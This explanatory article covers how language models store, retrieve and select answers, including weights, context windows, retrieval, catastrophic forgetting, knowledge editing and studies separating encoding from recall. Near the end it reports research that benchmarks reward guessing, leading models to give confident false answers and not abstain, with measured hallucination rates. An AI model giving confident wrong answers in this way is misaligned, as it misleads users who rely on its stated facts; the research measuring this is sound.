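# Memory, retrieval and answer consistency in large language models, and what their limits mean for unsupervised use

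## What do memory, retrieval and answer selection mean in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then build it into products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out routine office work. A product's output depends on what information the model has available at that moment and how the model turns it into one particular answer. Users tend to describe any lapse as "forgetting", a word that covers several different faults, each with its own repair.

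### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives "apple" as an example of a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". The list of all possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training. Liu describes the model as a mathematical function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers in the neural network that determine what the function computes.

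The calculation first gives each possible next token a raw score *s*. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Suppose the text so far is "The refund limit is $" and only three continuations matter: "100" with a score of 2, "200" with a score of 1 and "50" with a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Software then chooses one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This continues until the model produces a special end token or the output reaches a length limit. Many recent models generate thinking in the same way, as text that works through the problem before the answer.

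The software can choose each token by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. Random draws usually use a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) stresses the difference between the learned probabilities and the text that one draw produces. In the example, a plain random draw gives "200" about one time in four, although "100" is more probable. The chosen token also becomes input for everything after it, so one unlucky draw can skew the rest of the answer. Answer selection means choosing one output from the several that a model could give to the same input, and a user who asks once sees only one of them.

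### Where information can sit

Information can influence an answer from three places. Lin and *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey comparing memory in brains and AI systems, both use this division.

| Place | Who writes to it | How long it lasts | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer trains or edits the model again | Through the calculation behind each token |
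| Context window | The user, the surrounding software, and the model through its own output | For one request, unless the software sends the text again | Directly, as input |
| External memory | People, the surrounding software, or the model through a command to save | Until someone or some program deletes or replaces it | Only after software copies text from it into the context window |

Developers adjust the weights in stages, first to predict the next token across the whole body of text, and later with example answers and human ratings. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so a customer who corrects a chatbot changes the conversation but not the weights. Engineers can't simply look up a fact in the weights either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, review evidence that some layers behave like a store of keys and values, and that researchers can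 alter single facts there, but they stress that reading from the weights is not a literal query. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a detail such as a user's birthday is hard to locate in the weights and hard to delete, and that each new fact needs more training, so most deployed agents keep such details outside the model.

The context window is the text a model can read at one time. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counts almost everything towards it, including the operator's instructions, the whole conversation, documents, images, search results and the response as the model generates it. In November 2026 the page listed a size of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's recent models and 200,000 for its others. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with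 each new one. The same applies between conversations. In a basic setup, the model has no access to last week's chat unless the application supplies it, as Kumari (2026) explains for newspaper readers in *AI amnesia*.

External memory can be a text file, a database or an archive of old conversations. It can hold far more than the context window and outlast any session, but a fact stored there has no effect on an answer until a copy reaches the window. The names can therefore cause some confusion, because a retrieved document comes from external memory but is part of the context by the time the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues settle such cases by experiment. If the model still gives the fact with search and tools switched off and no earlier conversation available, the fact comes from the weights. If the model can give the fact only while it is in the prompt, the fact belongs to the context.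 If the answer depends on a passage that a search returned, the fact belongs to external memory. Lin uses the same distinction against two popular beliefs, that chatbots remember everything about their users and that they remember nothing. Either may be roughly true of a given product, but it is more useful to ask where that product stores information and how it reuses it.

"Memory" here refers to a function. Zhang and colleagues define it as a lasting state that is written, can be accessed later, and reliably affects the model's output. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) borrow terms such as "episodic" and "working" memory from psychology, but warn that the shared vocabulary is not evidence that human and model memory are equivalent. The two differ in ways that make human experience a poor guide to where a model will fail. According to *From Observation to Intervention*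 (2026), language models have no memory of personally experienced events with their setting and emotion. But *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that text in the context window does not fade with time, as a person's memory of a sentence does. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models scored almost perfectly on all ten memory tasks unless the experimenters built in a human-like limit.

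### Agents, harnesses and search

An agent is a language model working in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The ordinary software around the model is called the harness, and Liu gives the usual equation, agent = model + harness.

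In each turn of the loop, the harness puts together the context and passes it to the model. The model generates text, which may contain a request in a fixed format, for instance to look up order 4417. The harness detects the request, runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many other functions of the harness, including deciding which tools the model may use, where to store the state of the work, when to check results and when to stop. If the work no longer fits in the context window, the harness may also replace earlier parts with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Much of an AI product's apparent memory comes from its harness, so two products built on the same model can differ widely in what they retain from one week to the next.

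An external store is only useful if the harness can find the right item in it. Searching for exact words works when the question and the note use the same ones, but a note about "refunds" will not match a customer who wants "my money back". Embedding search gets round this. A separate model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its training makes texts with similar meanings come out with similar lists. The harness computes embeddings for all stored notes in advance. When a question arrives, it computes one for the question and compares it with each of the others, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as directions in space:

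similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means no relation. The harness copies the closest few notes, the "top *k*", into the context window before the model answers. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and according to Han and colleagues, its original version fetched passages from Wikipedia. The method is still the common choice. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four recent memory systems in *MemFail*. Three retrieve the top *k* notes by embedding similarity, and the fourth follows links between the people and things in its notes.

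Similarity of meaning doesn't show which of two notes is current. A current note about the refund limit and an outdated one cover the same subject in nearly the same words. A customer's question might score 0.83 against the old note and 0.81 against the new one, and the old note would rank higher because the formula doesn't account for date. To prevent this, the harness has to filter by date, or something has to remove the old note beforehand.

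### Keeping, finding and settling on an answer

For earlier information to affect what an agent does, the system has to keep it, find it again when it matters, and settle on an answer that uses it. Researchers often divide these steps further. Within the first step, Garg and colleagues separate summarising a conversation from storing the summary, and Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, separate writing a record from updating it. Keeping and finding are also distinct for facts in a model's weights, because a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, therefore score long-term storage and long-term retrieval as separate abilities. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of that year, 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval.

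A shop might use an assistant to handle refunds. On Monday the manager tells it that the refund cap is 200 dollars. On Thursday, in a separate conversation, she tells it that the cap is now 100 dollars. The following week a customer requests a 150-dollar refund, and the assistant approves it.

The system may never have kept the change. Thursday's conversation may not have been saved, or a summary may have recorded that the manager discussed refunds but left out the figure. Or the new figure may have reached the store, but the update step didn't remove the old note. Garg and colleagues illustrate this error with a system that still lists Dan as a pizza lover after being told that he now hates pizza. An update can also remove a fact that should have stayed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, replacing a fact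 about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. A version with 8 billion weights kept the fact about the car. If the figure of 100 is missing from the store, no search can retrieve it.

Alternatively, the store may hold both notes, but the search ranks Monday's first and Thursday's just below the cutoff, so the model applies the cap in Monday's note. Its reasoning may be faultless, and if it cites its source, it will cite a real note, which makes the error harder to notice. Jiang and colleagues deliberately planted errors in stored records and found that these, too, reached the answer looking like valid evidence.

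In the remaining case, Thursday's note is in the context window with the right cap, but the assistant still approves the refund on some runs. If the model assigns a 10 percent chance to an answer that grants the request, random sampling will produce such an answer about one time in ten. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test of agents that must fill in the details of an action from earlier conversations, counts such cases separately as "retrieved-but-unused" evidence.

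The customer receives 150 dollars each time. Mao and colleagues point out that the assistant's outward behaviour alone cannot show which stage failed, though repeating the request gives a hint. A missing note makes the assistant consistently wrong, whereas a bad draw makes it wrong only some of the time. A bad search falls in between, because rewording the request may bring up the other note. The amount requested also matters, because an assistant working from the old cap will correctly approve 50 dollars and correctly refuse 250. Only a request above 100 and up to 200 dollars exposes the fault, so a test that left out that range would pass a broken system.

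To find the cause of a wrong answer, an engineer has to inspect the system itself. The engineer can check whether the store holds the new cap, then whether the cap reached the context window, and then run the same request many times with the correct note in place. Jiang and colleagues used a similar method on 467 wrong answers from one memory system, replacing the output of each stage with a correct version to see when the answer became correct. They traced 394 of the failures to a source, with 28 percent beginning in writing or updating a record, 34 percent in retrieval and 38 percent in the answer itself. The system ran on a small model with 4 billion weights and handled conversations that included images, so the proportions are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. But the results show that all three kinds of failure can be common in a single system, and an overall error rate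 does not distinguish between them.

Each failure needs a different repair. A lost change needs better rules for writing and replacing notes, and a bad search needs dates or a different ranking. To stop approvals that ignore a correct limit, the shop could add a fixed check to the harness that blocks any refund above it. But if the check reads the limit from Monday's note, it will let the 150-dollar refund through every time.

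## Why does a deployed model not learn from its own work?

The refund assistant handles its thousandth request with the same weights as its first, because neither the manager's corrections nor its mistakes change them.

Part of the reason is that producing text only runs the calculation forwards, from tokens to probabilities. Learning needs a further calculation that compares the output with a correct one and works out how to change each weight. A deployed assistant often has no correct output to compare with, because nobody marks which of its approvals were wrong. One set of weights also usually serves many customers, so a change for one shop would alter the answers for all the others. A developer could address both problems by collecting corrections and training a separate copy for each shop, but training a model on something new tends to damage its existing abilities.

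### How an update damages older knowledge

Training expresses the model's error as a single number, the loss *L*, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers it:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The gradient ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Training a model on a new fact can break an answer it already had right, as a model with two weights shows. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 and both weights start at 1, so the input (1,1) gives 2. Suppose 2 is correct, and the model must now learn that the input (1,0), which currently gives 1, should give 3. With half the squared error as the loss, L = ½(output − 3)², the gradient is (1 − 3)·1 = −2 for w1 and (1 − 3)·0 = 0 for w2, so only w1 changes. At a learning rate of 1, a single step raises w1 to 3. The new input now gives 3, as it should, but the old input (1,1) gives 4. The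 loss didn't include the old input, so nothing in the calculation kept its output at 2.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, trace it back to work from 1989 and say it happens because every task depends on the same weights. A smaller learning rate doesn't remove the conflict. At 0.5, the first step in the example moves w1 to 2, and both inputs then give wrong answers.

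The small model can store both facts. The weights (3,−1) give 3 for the new input and 2 for the old one, and training on the two examples together would find them. Mixing old material into new training in this way is called replay. Lin and colleagues accept that replay works but doubt that it scales, because the amount of material to rehearse grows with everything the model learns. Developers also train modern models in several rounds, and a replay mixture would have to preserve the results of each.

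### Ways of writing new facts into the weights

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new material. To measure its side effects, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all 1.3 billion weights of a model on 1,000 trivia facts, taught in sequence and each in many paraphrases. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, fell by 89 percent. Above a very small learning rate, the model became worse at the new facts as well as the old tasks.

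A popular alternative called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the addition contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in W. An engineer can remove the addition to get the original model back, but while it is in place, it is part of the calculation for every input, old or new. In the trivia experiment, LoRA still lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 71 percent.

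Knowledge editing aims at one fact at a time. It relies on the evidence, mentioned earlier, that some layers of a model behave like a store of keys and values. An editor finds the pattern of numbers *k* that the subject of the fact produces in such a layer, and changes the layer's weights so that *k* leads to a new value *v*. The simplest formula for this is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With the earlier numbers, W = (1,1), k = (1,0) and v = 3, the result is (3,1). These are the same weights that the gradient step produced, so the output for the input (1,1) is wrong by the same amount. The output for any other key changes in proportion to its overlap with k, so only facts whose keys don't overlap with k are unaffected. More careful methods choose the change that least affects the outputs for common keys. An edit also doesn't update the consequences of a fact. A model edited to give the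 refund cap as 100 dollars may still generate the statement that a 150-dollar refund needs no approval, because that statement has its own key.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, tries to keep the overlap small from the start. They replaced one middle layer of the model with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token reads only a few dozen in each of four parallel lookups. When new text arrives, training changes only the slots that this text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. The score for slot *i* is:

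score(i) = (share of the new text's lookups that go to slot i) · log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

Here N is the number of sample batches of ordinary text, 1,000 in the experiment, and n_i is the number of those batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is log(1001/1001) = 0, and training leaves the slot unchanged however much the new text uses it. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. For the trivia facts, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. In the two-weight example, this would be like adding a third weight that only the new input uses. Setting that weight to 2 produces the correct answer of 3 for the new input without changing the old answer.

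With this method the model learned as many of the new facts as with the other methods, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by 11 percent. Choosing which slots to train mattered as much as the memory layer, because forgetting returned when the researchers trained every slot that the new text touched. The comparison slightly favours their method, since they gave it a simpler update rule that further reduced forgetting, but the model also forgot less with it than with the other methods under the same rule.

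Later work gives stronger evidence that sparse memory fine-tuning forgets little than that it learns as much as other methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that the method learned quickly and forgot very little, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a model with 0.5 billion weights and trained it for a medical exam. Its exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests of older abilities stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but clearly lowered both of the other scores. Protecting old knowledge may therefore mean learning less. The models that Lin's and Gupta's teams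 used are also tiny by commercial standards, and a thousand facts is far fewer than an assistant would meet in a year of work.

Another approach is to have a model write many versions of each new text and train on those, because a model that trains on one sentence over and over may learn little more than its wording. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues cut the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions into 1,824 passages and used a technique called Active Reading to generate varied rewrites of each. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better with this material than with the bare trivia facts. Their best versions matched the sparse method on the target questions, but they still caused more forgetting, as measured by other tests. If a rewrite misstates its source, training also puts the mistake into the model's weights, where it is hard to find and remove.

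### What the zero for memory storage measures

If a model's weights don't change in use, a test of lasting memory should show it. In the best-known result of this kind, published in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for long-term memory storage. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score ten abilities equally, two of which concern long-term memory. Storage is the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". Retrieval is the fluency and precision with which a system accesses the knowledge it already has.

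| Ability | Part | Example of a test | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Associative | Encrypt a message with a named cipher learned two days earlier | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | Meaningful | Answer questions about the plot of a 3,000-word story | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | Verbatim | Repeat a phone number | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Fluency | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 6 | 4 | 4 |
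| Retrieval | Avoiding hallucination | Give false answers to under 5 percent of a set of factual questions, without search | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total score rose from 27 to 57 out of 100 between the two models, but neither memory score changed. The retrieval points have little to do with whether a model learns from its own work, because the retrieval tests draw on knowledge from training.

The storage result depends heavily on the test's rules. The tester must run every test in a new session, typically after "48 hours' worth of experiences", with external tools switched off. A model with fixed weights then starts with an empty context window and no store to consult, so it can't have kept the phone number and would score zero, however capable it was otherwise.

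According to its maker, OpenAI, the ChatGPT product could save memories from April 2024 and draw on earlier chats from April 2025, both before the zero score. One of the storage tests asks whether the system still follows a user's instruction to "always use the Oxford comma" a week later, a task well suited to a saved memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of a tool to disable and don't say how to treat a product's own memory. Still, the most sensible reading is that the zero describes the model without these features. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, lists the comparability of memory and tool conditions among the open questions about this kind of test. Disabling tools is reasonable when comparing a model with a person who isn't allowed to take notes, but a shop is buying the whole product,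 including its memory features.

In August 2026 the project's website still gave official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 in an agent's harness to do better, especially on memory, but this is a guess and he doubts it would get full marks. We would learn little from rescoring under the original rules, because a 2026 model with fixed weights and no memory store would get zero again. Running the same tests with the memory features on would be more informative.

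A 2026 post by OpenAI describes similar tests of three generations of ChatGPT's memory, including whether a memory stays correct as time passes. For instance, a note that the user is planning a party for next Saturday is out of date by Sunday. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports that factual recall was 41.5 percent accurate in the 2024 version, 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in June 2026. On time-sensitive facts, accuracy rose from 9.4 percent for the original version to 75.1 percent. These are a company's measurements of its own product, reported second-hand, and they can't be converted to the other scale. But if they are roughly right, the product retained a good deal while the bare model scored zero, and even the latest version failed to recall about one fact in six.

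### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the ways products work around the missing storage, using a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. A very long context window can take the place of long-term memory, but they consider this inefficient and say that it can overload the model's attention and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search makes up for unreliable recall of facts in the weights, but they argue that it also hides the lack of a lasting, updatable memory of the system's own experience. One remedy they suggest is a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in, though the experiments on forgetting show why this is difficult.

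In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps between GPT-5 and a full score under the definition, which Khoja co-wrote. But they think that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, well short of a complete change of approach.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, is less optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in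 Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if models were about to learn on the job as people do. The argument isn't conclusive, since teaching a common skill once in training could still be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the view that existing methods may be enough. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he said that "models learn within the context" and that developers might train them to do this better. In the same answer, he also suggested updating the weights while the model works through a context. So he and Patel disagree mainly about whether ideas close to current ones will be enough.

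Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes extremely long contexts as one way to approach continual learning. It says that context windows have grown about thirtyfold a year and that models have become much better at using them, though it agrees that present windows are too short. An office assistant that reads and writes a total of 30,000 tokens a day would fill a window of 1 million tokens, the size Anthropic lists for its recent models, in 33 days. A window of 15 million tokens would last 500 days. An agent that reads large files all day could fill the smaller window within a day.

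Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field has so far largely treated continual learning as a matter of managing context. This seems reasonable for facts. A new refund cap fits in one line that a person can check and delete, and adding it doesn't change what else the model can do. Skill is harder to put into a note. An experienced clerk may recognise a dishonest claim without being able to state the rule, and a list of past cases only helps if the model can draw the right lesson from them each time it reads them. Neither OpenAI's recall figures nor the experiments with trivia facts measure how well a model learns skills. Patel's objection is mostly about skills, so better memory for facts doesn't answer it.

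The two routes may also work together. Chan's talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, presented results on the idea that learning within the context helps a model identify which task it is doing. Training could then change the weights for that task and leave the others alone.

Chan also warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single model that does not change. If the refund assistant updated its weights every night, a test it passed in May would be weak evidence about how it behaved in June. Changes to its notes can also alter its behaviour between tests, but the manager can read those changes.

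## Why does a model fail to recall facts that its weights contain?

A model can also fail to recall facts from its own training. It may give the wrong name for a band's bassist even though its training text almost certainly included the band's Wikipedia article. Ordinary tests only mark such an answer wrong, so a poor result, such as GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for retrieval, doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or the model has it but can't produce it. Fixing the first problem requires more training text or a larger model, whereas fixing the second may only require a different prompt, some thinking, or changes to the later stages of training.

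### Testing encoding and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test that distinguishes facts a model hasn't encoded from facts it has encoded but can't recall. The test uses only the model's behaviour, because outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial models. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it inside the passage where it originally appeared. It counts as known if the model can also supply it in answer to questions asked without the passage, whatever their wording or direction.

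One fact in the test is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions.

| Form | Questions | What the model receives | Correct answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The start of the Wikipedia article, up to the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
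| Question with passage | 1 | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Forward | 2 | A bare question about who formed Love and Money with the three musicians | Bobby Paterson | Recall |
| Backward | 2 | A bare question about which band Paterson formed with them | Love and Money | Recall |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Each forward and backward question with four options | As above | Recognition |

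The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the responses. The score for a question is:

g = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

The score for each question is the share of correct answers, leaving out partly correct answers and refusals. Three correct answers, one wrong answer and four partly correct answers or refusals therefore give 3/4, or 0.75. A model passes a question if it scores above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions, which are always asked with thinking switched off. It counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four forward and backward questions.

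Suppose a model completes the article with Paterson's name every time and names him in answer to both forward questions. On the backward questions, however, it names another Scottish band, Deacon Blue, in six of eight responses. The fact is then encoded but not known. If the model picks Love and Money from four options, it can recognise the answer that it failed to produce. If it passes the backward questions with thinking switched on, the fact counts as recalled with thinking.

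### What the models could recall

Calderon and colleagues ran the full test of 2,150 facts on 13 models, each with and without thinking, and collected about 4.5 million responses. The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
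|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them. (The paper also gives this range as 25 to 33 percent, but its table supports the higher figures.) In models trained to use thinking, turning it on recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. For GPT-5, it recovered 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points.

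Larger size mainly helped with encoding. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the share of facts missing from the weights fell from 85 to 23 percent, but the share that was encoded but couldn't be recalled rose. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, encoding hardly changed, while the share of facts that the model couldn't recall even with thinking fell from 18 to 11 percent. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a 35 percent lower error rate for the newer model on a separate test of answering factual questions from memory. That test doesn't separate encoding from recall, but the WikiProfile results suggest that better recall was the main reason. However, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table.

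Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded rare facts and 84.6 percent of the encoded popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to a lack of room in the weights, but that is a poor explanation for failing to recall a fact the weights already contain.

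### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer "What is B?", and called this the reversal curse. One explanation is that training works from left to right. In the article about Love and Money, the band's name comes first, so training raises the probability of "Bobby Paterson" after text about the band. That step doesn't directly raise the probability of "Love and Money" after text about Paterson. If some layers work like a store of keys and values, the band would be the key and the bassist the value, with no entry leading from the bassist to the band.

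Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 models they tested answered backward questions less accurately than forward ones. GPT-5, for instance, answered 82.9 percent of forward questions about encoded facts correctly, and 74 percent of backward ones. But in multiple choice, backward questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that only recall fails.

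The multiple-choice result doesn't fully support this. The options include the name "Love and Money", so a model with only the forward link, from the band to Paterson, could use that link to pick the right answer. In this example, one of the wrong options is also easier to rule out, because the question names Friends Again as the musicians' former band. The result is good evidence that the weights contain the fact, but it doesn't show whether they link the two names in both directions.

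Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between the directions from 9 points to 2. It may work partly by turning a bare question into something like multiple choice, because a model that writes down the names of several Scottish bands has then put the right one in its own context. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the general benefit of thinking:

- It could make the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is right.
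- It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, for instance that a Manchester band probably played its first show at a well-known Manchester club.
- It could help the model reach the stored fact itself.

The researchers reject the idea that thinking helps models trained to use it mainly by making their answers more varied, because these models also became more consistently right. The Gemma models had no such training, and prompting them to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one right answer but less consistent. Thinking also recovered at most about 20 percent of the facts that weren't encoded, compared with 40 to 65 percent of encoded ones, which suggests that it mostly helps the model recall facts it already encodes. Inference could still explain some of the difference, since a model that encodes one fact about a band probably encodes others from which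 it could infer that fact.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. This difference in criteria alone would produce a gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each question of either kind, independently of the others. It would then encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66 percent. The 33-point gap is about the size of GPT-5's, even though the questions that test recall are no harder in this example than those that test encoding.

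Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions account for less than this. GPT-5's results give a rough idea of how much. It passed both forward questions for 83 percent of the facts it encoded, but passed all four questions, including the two backward ones, for only about 65 percent. So roughly half of its failures appear only when it must also answer backward questions. Someone who asks only forward questions, such as who plays bass in a named band, would see about 17 percent of the encoded facts fail, compared with 35 percent under the stricter definition.

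The definitions may also exaggerate the effect of rarity. Under the same assumption of independence, a drop in accuracy on single questions from 95 to 88 percent would lower the share of known facts from 81 to 60 percent, but the share of encoded facts only from 99.8 to 98.6 percent.

Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides are safer, such as those between thinking on and off or between the forward and backward directions. The encoding figures also stay high under a much stricter pass mark of 0.99. Some facts may still pass as encoded because the passage helps the model guess. The Love and Money article, for example, names the other three founders just before the gap, so the model can rule them out. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and remove faulty questions, but when they checked 50 facts that three of four leading models had got wrong, they found errors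 in three.

The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the finding that a model encodes 98 percent of them doesn't apply to specialist manuals or a shop's own rules. The model can't recall the refund cap by thinking longer, because the cap was never in its weights.

### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

When recall failed in WikiProfile, the models nearly always gave a wrong answer. Partial answers and refusals made up less than 5 percent of responses, though the prompts asked for only a short answer.

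When a model fails to recall a fact, it is likely to guess because of the way it produces text. The software draws some continuation even if the model has no useful information, and a pure guess looks the same in print as an answer that had a 99 percent probability. "I don't know" is another possible continuation, and it will only appear when it should if training has made it more probable than a plausible answer in the cases where recall fails.

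Many tests give developers little reason to train for this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, repeat an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward guessing, and that developers who train models to do well on them reinforce overconfidence. Under ordinary scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* points from a guess, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs *t* points, the expected score becomes:

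p − t(1 − p)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*/(1 + *t*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold rises to 90 percent. An office that loses far more from a wrong refund than it gains from a quick answer has a high *t*, but a model trained under ordinary scoring will tend to answer as if *t* were zero.

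The argument shows that benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, but it doesn't prove that they are the main cause of guessing. Human raters who prefer confident answers could also encourage it. Models with similar knowledge guess at very different rates, so a model that lacks knowledge doesn't have to guess.

### How often models give a false answer

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their AA-Omniscience benchmark originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model gets no documents or search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. One question is about the heating value of coke made from coal, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a statement of uncertainty counts as an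 abstention. With *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* unanswered questions, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the percentage of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer fully correctly. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, although only 10 percent of all its answers are false.

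Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent at its highest effort setting, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so Astra didn't achieve the lower rate by withholding correct answers. For example, if Sol had answered 50 percent of the questions correctly and Astra 54 percent, false answers would have fallen from 46 percent of all questions (92 percent of the remaining 50) to about 23 percent (51 percent of the remaining 46).

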